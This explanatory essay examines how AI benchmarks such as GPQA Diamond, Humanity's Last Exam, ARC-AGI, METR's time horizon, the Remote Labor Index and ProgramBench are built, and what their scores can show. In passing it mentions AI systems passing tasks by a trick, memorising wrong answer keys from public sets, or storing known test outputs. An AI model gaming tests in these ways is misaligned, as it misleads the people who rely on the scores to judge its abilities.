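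GPQA Diamond, the best-known part of the benchmark, contains the 198 questions on which both checking specialists agreed with the writer's answer and at most one of the three outsiders chose it. The outsiders' failures show that the answer is hard to look up. They also make it more likely that the writer's answer is wrong, since outsiders would be unlikely to choose it if it were, but the specialists' agreement largely offsets this risk.

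Requiring two experts to confirm each answer removes most questions that few experts can work out. If experts who cannot work out an answer guess among the four options, a question that 90% of the experts in a field can work out has an 86% chance of getting past both of them, while a question that only 10% can work out has an 11% chance. The requirement guards against errors in the answer key, but it also keeps the questions within the reach of ordinary specialists. A perfect score would show that a system can answer what specialists in three sciences can answer between them, which no single person can do, but not that it can do anything those specialists could not.

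Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index of AI systems on September 4, 2026, because the leading systems had saturated it.

### Humanity's Last Exam: AI systems must fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was an attempt to make a benchmark that AI models would not quickly saturate. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions, 41% of which are in mathematics, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a *Nature* article by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. One biology question asks how many paired tendons a small bone supports in hummingbirds, the only birds in their order that have this bone.

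Before contributors could submit a question, they had to try it on leading AI systems, four for questions with images and six for questions with text only. If the question had a short exact answer, every system had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one system could get it right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these conditions and went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these down to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose the public questions and a private set. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

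The reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines, and they did not have to find the answer themselves. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, estimated that a review would take three to five minutes and told reviewers that they could skip verifying a contributor's reasoning if this would take more than five. By comparison, the engineers who rebuilt SWE-bench Pro spent an average of 33 minutes on each original task.

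HLE can therefore include questions that GPQA Diamond would exclude. Only the contributor has to know the answer, so perhaps only a handful of people in the world could answer a given question. Someone still had to write the answer key, so a system can earn marks only for answers that some person already knew. Any system that does well will nevertheless outscore every individual human, since nobody has mastered more than a hundred subjects. The *Nature* article treats a high score as evidence of expert-level performance on closed questions, but says that such a score alone would not suggest an ability to do research independently.

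### How the search for hard questions collects wrong keys

The test that HLE's contributors had to pass does not distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. A contributor who writes a wrong key by mistake will usually pass, because systems that answer the question correctly will be marked wrong.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that 5% of HLE's 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that the AI systems never gave the answer in a wrong key. All 3,500 of these attempts would then have been among the 13,000 that went to review, so 27% of the reviewed questions would have had wrong keys. The 5% is invented, and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question, but neither changes the direction of the effect. The effect also grows as AI systems improve, because they answer more of the sound questions correctly and so fewer of those get through, while questions with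 wrong keys still do.

The rewards may have added to the problem. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* asks whether the prizes encouraged obscure or convoluted questions. The benchmark's guidelines also encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding options, when an AI system reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This removes lucky successes, but it also gives the contributor another chance to find a version that the systems get wrong.

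When the answer key is wrong, systems lose marks for correct answers and gain them for sharing the contributor's misconception. Even a small share of faulty questions can reorder a ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after an earlier team corrected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% were invalid.

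### The audit of the chemistry and biology answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the answers and contributors' reasoning for HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers. It blamed the incentives given to question writers, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

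HLE's organisers had run their own audits. In two rounds, they asked students from top American universities to solve 200 sampled questions in full. The student, the question's author and the organisers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers checked the rest of the exam for the common faults it had revealed. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. After FutureHouse's criticism, they commissioned a review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

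They gave several reasons for the gap between 18% and 29%. The rate in their own review rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for the best possible answer. Other questions drew on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can rarely confirm from the literature.

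The first of these reasons is good, since a lone objector is often mistaken, but the last is harder to accept. If a key rests on unpublished results, a conflict with published papers doesn't prove it wrong, but nobody outside the contributor's laboratory can show that it is right. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes every question's solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", but the solutions to these questions are not. The question's author, who had a reason to defend the key, also took part in reaching agreement. Even by the makers' lower figure, nearly one in five of these answers was in dispute.

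### What the scores mean now

OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam in early 2025, at 8%. It was also one of the systems whose failures had been used to select the questions, so most of its correct answers were to questions that it had missed once and got right on another try. The makers warned that small changes in scores near zero were weak evidence of progress. Scores then rose quickly.

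| System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Full set | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | Full set | 25.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,158 text-only questions | 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE, with tools | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond, without tools | 68% |

The first two scores come from the *Nature* article, the third from Artificial Analysis, and the fourth from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the overall rise is far too large for tools or question selection alone to explain.

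Errors in the answer key account for a much larger share of a strong system's failures than of a weak one's. If all the disputed answers are wrong and no system ever gives one of them, these errors account for 15.4 of the 92 percentage points that o1 lost (17%) and 15.4 of the 25.8 that Fable 5.2 lost (60%). A system that answered every question correctly would then score about 85%. A higher score would suggest that some of the disputed answers were right after all, or that the system had learned the wrong ones from the public set.

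The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. The firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the set. If the answer keys are correct, the other 32% are real failures, and they set a firmer upper bound on the model's ability than failures on the original exam do. However, requiring several experts to agree on an answer tends to remove the questions that only their authors can answer, as GPQA's rule does.

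### ARC-AGI: ordinary people must succeed

ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, deliberately includes only tasks that people can solve, because the foundation wants to find things that people can do and machines cannot. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

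A task was included only if it had been solved by "two people in two attempts or less". *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post about the foundation's technical report, reports that the foundation tested 407 people on computers in a conference room. They received a fee for coming and $5 for each task they solved. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. A task with several test grids qualified if two people had each solved at least one of the grids. More than 300 candidate tasks did not meet this standard.

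This filter is much less strict than GPQA's. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, the chance that at least two of them succeed is 26%. If only two people tried it and both had to succeed, the chance would be 1%. ARC-AGI-2 can therefore include tasks that most people fail, and the post makes the same point about tasks that got in by luck.

The published human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each task, but they were different people for different tasks. An average of about 4.8 participants solved each of the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems, so the average person's success rate was at most about 53%. GPT-5.2 reached that level, and a version of Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%.

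A score above 53% shows that a system solves more of these puzzles than the average participant did under the same rules. That average may understate what the participants could do, because they had 90 minutes and earned money for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles and try easier ones. The score also doesn't show how the system compares with the best human solvers. Nor can it reveal an ability that people lack, because at least two people had solved each task, or part of it, so a system that scored 100% would have matched the participants as a group.

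Another explanation in the post for the low human average is that some puzzles have several equally good answers and people picked one that wasn't counted as correct. Gemini's score of 85% makes this unlikely for most tasks, since a system that had to guess between valid answers would do worse. The score also shows that a human average can be well below the highest possible score on a test.

The successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games whose rules players must discover, and still requires that ordinary people can complete them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies a related idea to everyday tasks. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy but that leading models can still get wrong, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right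 in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across families of four related prompts. Choosing tasks that people find easy does no harm here, because the test is meant to measure reliability on simple tasks and not the models' highest ability.

### Looking for faulty questions by statistics

HLE's audits required people to solve questions one by one. Truong and colleagues instead look for faulty questions using patterns in AI systems' results, as Land and Bikel did, but they use a different signal. From the assumption behind any average score, that one number captures a system's ability, they derive the logistic model described earlier, in which stronger systems are more likely to succeed on every question. Any two questions should then be positively correlated, because a system that gets one right is more likely to get the other right. A question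 with low or negative correlations with the rest may be faulty.

Their main signal is the average tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two right-or-wrong results are linked, assuming that each reflects a continuous underlying ability. Truong and colleagues applied it to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 AI models per benchmark, and gave the 50 most suspicious questions from each to human reviewers. In the best case, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%.

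Many of these faults are simpler than those in HLE. On GSM8K, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird got better marks. A competent reviewer could settle most of the questions in the nine benchmarks, which did not include GPQA or HLE. The precision could be lower on research-level science.

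The method can help find wrong answer keys that only the strongest system contradicts. If every weaker system gives the keyed answer and the strongest gives a different one, scores on the question correlate negatively with ability, and the question should be flagged. A question that only the strongest system answers correctly is harder to judge, because an ability beyond all other systems would produce the same result.

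The answer depends on which signal the auditor uses. One of the signals that Truong and colleagues tested is the correlation between success on a question and the total score. If one of M systems succeeds, and its total is z standard deviations above the average, this correlation is

z / √(M − 1).

With 80 systems and a z of 2, it is 0.22. This value is positive, so the question doesn't violate the model, but it is low. An auditor who examines the 50 questions with the lowest values might still pick this one out, especially if the benchmark has few real faults.

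The tetrachoric correlation gives a different result when only the strongest system answers a question correctly. That question's correlation with any other question that some systems get right and others get wrong is as positive as the data allow if the strongest system gets the other question right, and as negative as the data allow if it gets it wrong. Leaving aside the corrections that software makes for such extreme cases, the average correlation is positive if the strongest system gets more than half of these other questions right, and negative if it gets fewer than half right. The question would therefore pass on a fairly easy benchmark but be flagged on a very hard one. On HLE in early 2025, a question that only o1 had answered correctly would probably have looked faulty, while the same question would probably look sound today if only Fable 5.2 answered it correctly.

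The lone success could also be misleading in the other direction. A system that has memorised a wrong key from the public set will be the only one to match it, and if it is also the strongest system, the numbers are the same as for a real discovery. If no system matches the key, the results do not vary and the correlation cannot be calculated. This excludes both the hardest sound questions and the wrong keys that no system happens to match.

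Truong and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for an expert to review the question, not as proof that it is invalid. They also tried having an AI model review 100 GSM8K questions first, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were in fact invalid. A person can easily check the model's reasons when the questions are school mathematics. When only one AI system in the world matches the answer key on a question, the reviewer may have to rely on the contributor's explanation, and would need to be able to follow it.

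## Human work as the scale: METR's time horizon and the Remote Labor Index

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam report the share of questions that a system answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has no such ceiling, because its unit is human working time and a task can always be longer. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to put the models of 2019 and 2025 on one scale. They also argued that the selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam biases the comparison with people.

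METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though readers often take it for the length of time an AI agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. Of the 170 tasks in the 2025 set, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as recognising a shell script by its file name. Another 97 ranged from one minute to 30 hours, and the other seven were machine-learning research problems that METR rated at eight hours each. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster.

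METR times contracted programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which for n times is the nth root of their product. If four engineers attempt a task, and two succeed after 2 hours and 4.5 hours while the other two give up after 8 hours, the task's length is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours.

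The AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50% for any value of β. This is the logistic model from item response theory, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time instead of estimating it from the AI systems' results.

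Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with β = 1 and a time horizon of four hours fits these results exactly. It predicts 94% success on 15-minute tasks and 6% on 64-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

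A success rate of 50% can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Human working time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI system.

### Failed attempts and missing times

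The two engineers who gave up in the example do not affect the task's length, because the length is the time people take to complete the task and those two never completed it. Failures were common in the 2025 set, where people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but only 286 of 558 (51%) at the longer ones.

If METR scored people the way it scores AI systems, they too would have a limited time horizon. Assuming that people fail more often as tasks get longer, their horizon would fall among the longer tasks. A system with a 12-hour time horizon should complete about half of the 12-hour tasks, and METR's contractors may have completed no more than that.

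Leaving out failures also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish tend to be the faster ones. The two engineers who gave up would have needed more than 8 hours each, if they could have finished at all. Counting 8 hours for each of them raises the task's length from 3 hours to 4.9, and the true figure would be higher. If the measured length of every task in a set increased by the same factor, every AI system's time horizon would increase by that factor too, even though the systems had not changed.

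Some tasks have no successful human attempt, or too few for a reliable average. METR rates these by an expert's estimate or by the time a person took while checking the task for faults. In the 2025 set, Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. Using estimates avoids the solvability filter that dropping these tasks would have imposed, but it makes the top of the scale depend on how well experts can guess.

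METR scores some tasks on a continuous scale and converts each score to a pass or fail using a threshold that is also based on human performance. For the seven research problems, the threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. A system that far exceeds the threshold gets the same credit as one that barely reaches it, and finishing faster earns no extra credit.

### Whose working time

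Two competent people can take very different amounts of time to do the same work. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, mostly because they didn't already know the project. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

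METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It believes its task lengths probably overstate how long a professional would take to do equivalent work in a familiar job. Omitting failures biases the lengths in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Reaching the end of the scale

By early 2026, AI systems were close to being able to complete the longest tasks in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less and that METR would need much longer ones. METR (2026) had released a larger set in January, but it helped only for a short time. For that set, METR added 73 tasks that had since passed its quality checks and removed 15. It generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions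 were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or a system could pass them by a trick.

| | 2025 set | January 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number with measured times fell. With the new tasks, the time horizon had still doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth since 2023 looked faster than before. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

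METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the interval is so wide because the set had only 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best system would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that prediction much too low.

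The interval's upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while its lower end is the estimate divided by 2.3. The upper end depends on failures at long tasks, and Opus 4.6 had failed every attempt at only five of the 19 tasks. If one or two of those five are broken, the upper bound is less reliable than the interval suggests.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The limit came from the set of tasks, since the unit of measurement, human working time, has no maximum.

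### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR extended the scale on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set contains tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tests of judgement, on which AI systems did worse. METR still has AI systems attempt the tasks and relates their success to human working time.

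Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The January set gave doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the newer figure continues the recent trend.

But most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If experts misjudged all tasks by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but they may well misjudge long tasks more than short ones. Suppose their estimates are right for 8-hour tasks but twice too high for tasks they put at 64 hours. A system that progresses from the 8-hour tasks to the 64-hour ones would appear to have improved by three doublings, when it had improved by only two, from 8 hours to 32. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months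 would then really be 5.4 months. If experts instead underestimated long tasks, as people often do when planning their own projects, progress would be faster than it looks.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Faisal describes a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon on the companies' real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, while figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. If the companies rated tasks by the time their own employees need, much of this gap could arise because METR timed slower people. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers of the same code, and adjusting for that would leave a factor of about two to eight for the difficulty of real work.

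### Two reanalyses

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the January set. For 29% of those tasks, the human time was an expert's value. One version of their model is

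log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is the AI system's ability and f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. METR's model is the special case in which f is a straight line. All 26 systems share the same f, so it works as a conversion table from human working time to difficulty for AI. A fuller version of the model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks.

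The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted the models to part of the data, their more flexible models predicted the remaining results better than the straight line did.

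Nguyen and Fithian's finding weakens the idea that every doubling of the time horizon represents an equal step in ability, though they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. It also makes extrapolation riskier, because the curve bends in a range where METR has many tasks and measured human times. It could therefore also bend beyond the longest tasks, where there are few results to show it.

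The second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), deals with the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it is based on two or three attempts or on an estimate. Carrying the uncertainty in these lengths through to the final results widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

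The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because a doubling time depends on the ratio between systems' horizons. If counting failures raised the oldest system's horizon by 28% and the newest system's by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. The effect on the trend would be small, because METR's estimates rose by almost eight doublings, from about 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

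ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, those experts would have finished faster than typical contractors. METR would then have underestimated the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the treatment of failures. Replacing the 2025 task set with the January 2026 set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

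### What a task of 1,000 human hours would be

Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours in a month, so a 1,000-hour task would take one person six months. If the best AI system's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would more than triple before METR had a single human result. At that rate, a horizon of one working week would reach 1,000 hours in about 17 months. METR could hardly time humans on a set of such tasks before the tasks became too easy to measure the best AI systems.

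An estimate would have to replace the measurement. The obvious way to make one is to divide the project into parts that people have done before and add up the times. METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on one another. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on the problems at once. A 1,000-hour task could be the repair of a complicated system in which each repair reveals a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The more closely the parts depend on one another, the less reliable the sum of their times is as an estimate.

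Cotra doubts that many tasks of this kind exist. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a software project that would take one person a month can usually be split into parts, and a project that would take years almost always can. She gives one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a single conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. If most long projects consist of shorter tasks, AI agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might complete projects of any size by dividing them up. Their time horizon would grow enormously, even though none of them could do any single task that a person couldn't.

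Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a 1,000-hour project that 25 people could finish in a week would count as a one-week task, while the mathematician's year would still count as most of a year if colleagues could do little to speed it up. Calendar time would reflect difficulty better than total labour does, but it would be even harder to measure, because METR would have to hire whole teams.

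A system's expected success rate on 1,000-hour tasks also depends on how the parts of a task combine and whether the system repairs its mistakes. For a system with a time horizon of 40 hours and β = 1, METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 4%. But if a task consists of 25 separate 40-hour parts, and the system succeeds at each with a probability of 50% and never notices or repairs a failure, its chance of completing all of them is 0.5²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. A system that checks its work and tries again could do far better than 4%. Results on shorter tasks can't show which prediction is right, because the ability to find and repair mistakes matters more as the number of parts grows.

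An estimate of the human time for a 1,000-hour software project is a meaningful prediction, because an engineer could finish the project and test the estimate. If every mathematician who tried to prove a conjecture had failed, however, there would be no successful times to average, and the hours they had spent would give only a lower limit on the time needed. An expert's estimate would not describe anything a person could do. The time horizon can therefore be extended to work that people could do but have not had time for, but it cannot measure an AI system's success on a problem that people are unable to solve.

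### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) compares AI agents' work with the quality of human work instead of the time that work takes. The agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and a result counts as a success if evaluators judge it to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

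Each project has a professional's completed work for comparison, so a failure can't mean that the project was impossible. The 59% of projects on which Fable 5.2 fell short are good evidence of what it could not yet do, if the evaluators judged them fairly. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

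We learn less from the successes about how good a system is. Suppose one system's designs are just as good as the professional's on every project, while another's are so much better that every client would pay double. Both score 100%, because each success counts once however good the work is. Scores below 100% leave out the same information. Some of the results behind Fable 5.2's 41.3% may already be better than any freelancer could produce, but the percentage would be the same if all of them had only just passed.

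## Tasks built around an existing answer: ProgramBench, MirrorCode and BrowseComp

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators must compare every result with a professional's work. A test maker can avoid this comparison by starting from a known answer and deriving a task from it that a machine can grade, whether or not any person could do the task.

The earlier example of two primes and their product is the simplest case. Someone picks 7,919 and 104,729 and publishes the product, 829,348,951. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but a solver who tries the primes in order has to reject 999 of them before reaching 7,919. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Because the setter starts from the answer, no reviewer has to judge whether the task is solvable, and the hardest cases aren't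 filtered out at that step.

The product also contains all the information the solver needs, because a whole number has only one set of prime factors. Many planted solutions (answers that the test maker has hidden in a task) lack this property, so an answer exists but the test maker may not have shown enough information for anyone to recover it. *REBENCH* (2026) removes function names from compiled programs and asks AI models to restore them, and its makers can adjust the difficulty by removing more or fewer names. Each function had a name, but two programmers might name the same function differently, so the code may not determine the original name.

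### Rebuilding programs without their source code

ProgramBench and MirrorCode apply this method to software. An AI agent gets a working program and its user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original with any input but cannot read its code or use the internet. The tests compare only what the two programs do, so they cannot fail a solution for giving a function a different name, as some SWE-bench tests did.

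*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) contains 200 such tasks made from open-source programs, including the database SQLite and the audio and video converter FFmpeg. An AI agent wrote most of the hidden tests and took the rest from the projects' own collections. The agent read the source code, ran the program with various inputs and recorded the results. It then wrote more tests to reach lines of code that the earlier ones had missed. One test for the database DuckDB loads a table of two people and checks that a query for values above 150 returns Bob and not Alice. The researchers discarded tests that the original program did not pass every time, and tests that a dummy program could pass.

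MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has 25 target programs. According to Epoch AI, its tests come from the programs' own test suites, real-world data and AI-assisted generation. The agent can see about two-thirds of the tests and check its work against them any number of times. The remaining tests are hidden so that the agent cannot pass by storing a table of known inputs and outputs.

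| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 200 | 25 |
| Size of the originals | 212 to 2.7 million lines, median 8,635 | about 16,000 lines for gotree, one of the targets |
| Tests per program | 224 to 14,645, median 770 | hundreds to thousands |
| Tests the agent can see | none | 66% on average |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 7 days and 10 billion tokens on the leaderboard |
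| Programming language | the agent's choice | prescribed |
| Needed to solve a task | every test | every test |

None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 solved any ProgramBench task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved one task a week later. Early scores for Claude Fable 5 are hard to interpret because its safeguards can pass a request to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on 100% of ProgramBench.

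The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode at launch with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks. These results for both benchmarks predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they do not show what the best current systems can do.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions of gotree passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing an unusual case involving date annotations, so none of them counts as a solution under MirrorCode's rule.

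Opus 4.7 may have scored 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench partly because it put less effort into ProgramBench. It used an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, just over 1% of the cost of the gotree run. The time limit was rarely the reason, since the nine models chose to submit their work in 98.1% of all runs. With no visible tests, they may not have noticed how much was missing. A score of 0% under these conditions is weak evidence that the model would still fail with more persistence and better feedback.

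### Whether ProgramBench is possible

The other explanation is that some ProgramBench tasks are unfair, but Yang and colleagues argue that all of them are "solvable by construction". Each test records something the original program does consistently, and the agent can observe that behaviour by running the same command on its copy of the program. The choice of programming language doesn't make a task impossible either, because any general-purpose language can compute what another can. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation.

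*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post, objects that an agent can run the right command only if it has some reason to try it. The post's extreme example is a backdoor, a program that behaves normally until it receives one particular string. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible strings of eight lower-case letters. An agent that tried 1,000 per second would need more than six years to try them all, and ProgramBench allows six hours. The behaviour is observable in principle, but finding it would be hard in a way the post calls "orthogonal to intelligence".

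A milder version of this problem seems to occur in the benchmark. The post reports that the tests for seqtk, a program for analysing biological sequences, cover two subcommands that are not mentioned in the documentation given to the agent being tested. If so, the audit missed at least one case. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code and deliberately looked for parts of the program that ordinary use had not reached, which makes such cases more likely.

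Yang and colleagues accept that some behaviour may be hard to find, but they consider thorough exploration part of the ability they want to measure. They point out that a developer who joins an unfamiliar project also has to work out which questions to ask. This is a fair defence of testing unusual combinations of documented options, but not of testing a subcommand whose name appears nowhere, since an agent could find that only by guessing.

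Even a few such tests matter, because failing one test fails the whole task. Suppose one test in 1,000 requires undiscoverable behaviour and these tests are scattered at random. A task with the median 770 tests would then have a 46% chance (0.999⁷⁷⁰) of containing none, so more than half of the tasks of that size would be impossible. In practice, unfair tests probably cluster around particular features, as they do in seqtk, and so make fewer tasks impossible.

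The results at the 95% level are much less sensitive to this problem. A solution to a task with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still reach that level, yet Opus 4.7 reached it on only 3% of the tasks. A few unfair tests per program could explain why no model solved a task completely, but not why Opus 4.7 so rarely reached 95%. Most of the early failures were therefore probably real, even if some tasks are impossible to complete.

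A commenter on the post pointed out that a human result would help settle the matter, because a score of 0% means little if people would also score 0%. Yang and colleagues ran no human trials, but they guess that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or months. In the interview with Snorkel AI, one of ProgramBench's creators recalls that people also thought SWE-bench looked impossible when it came out. Systems went on to solve most of SWE-bench, but OpenAI's audit later found that many of the remaining tasks were broken, so this precedent supports both sides.

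### Ways to make rebuilding tasks fairer

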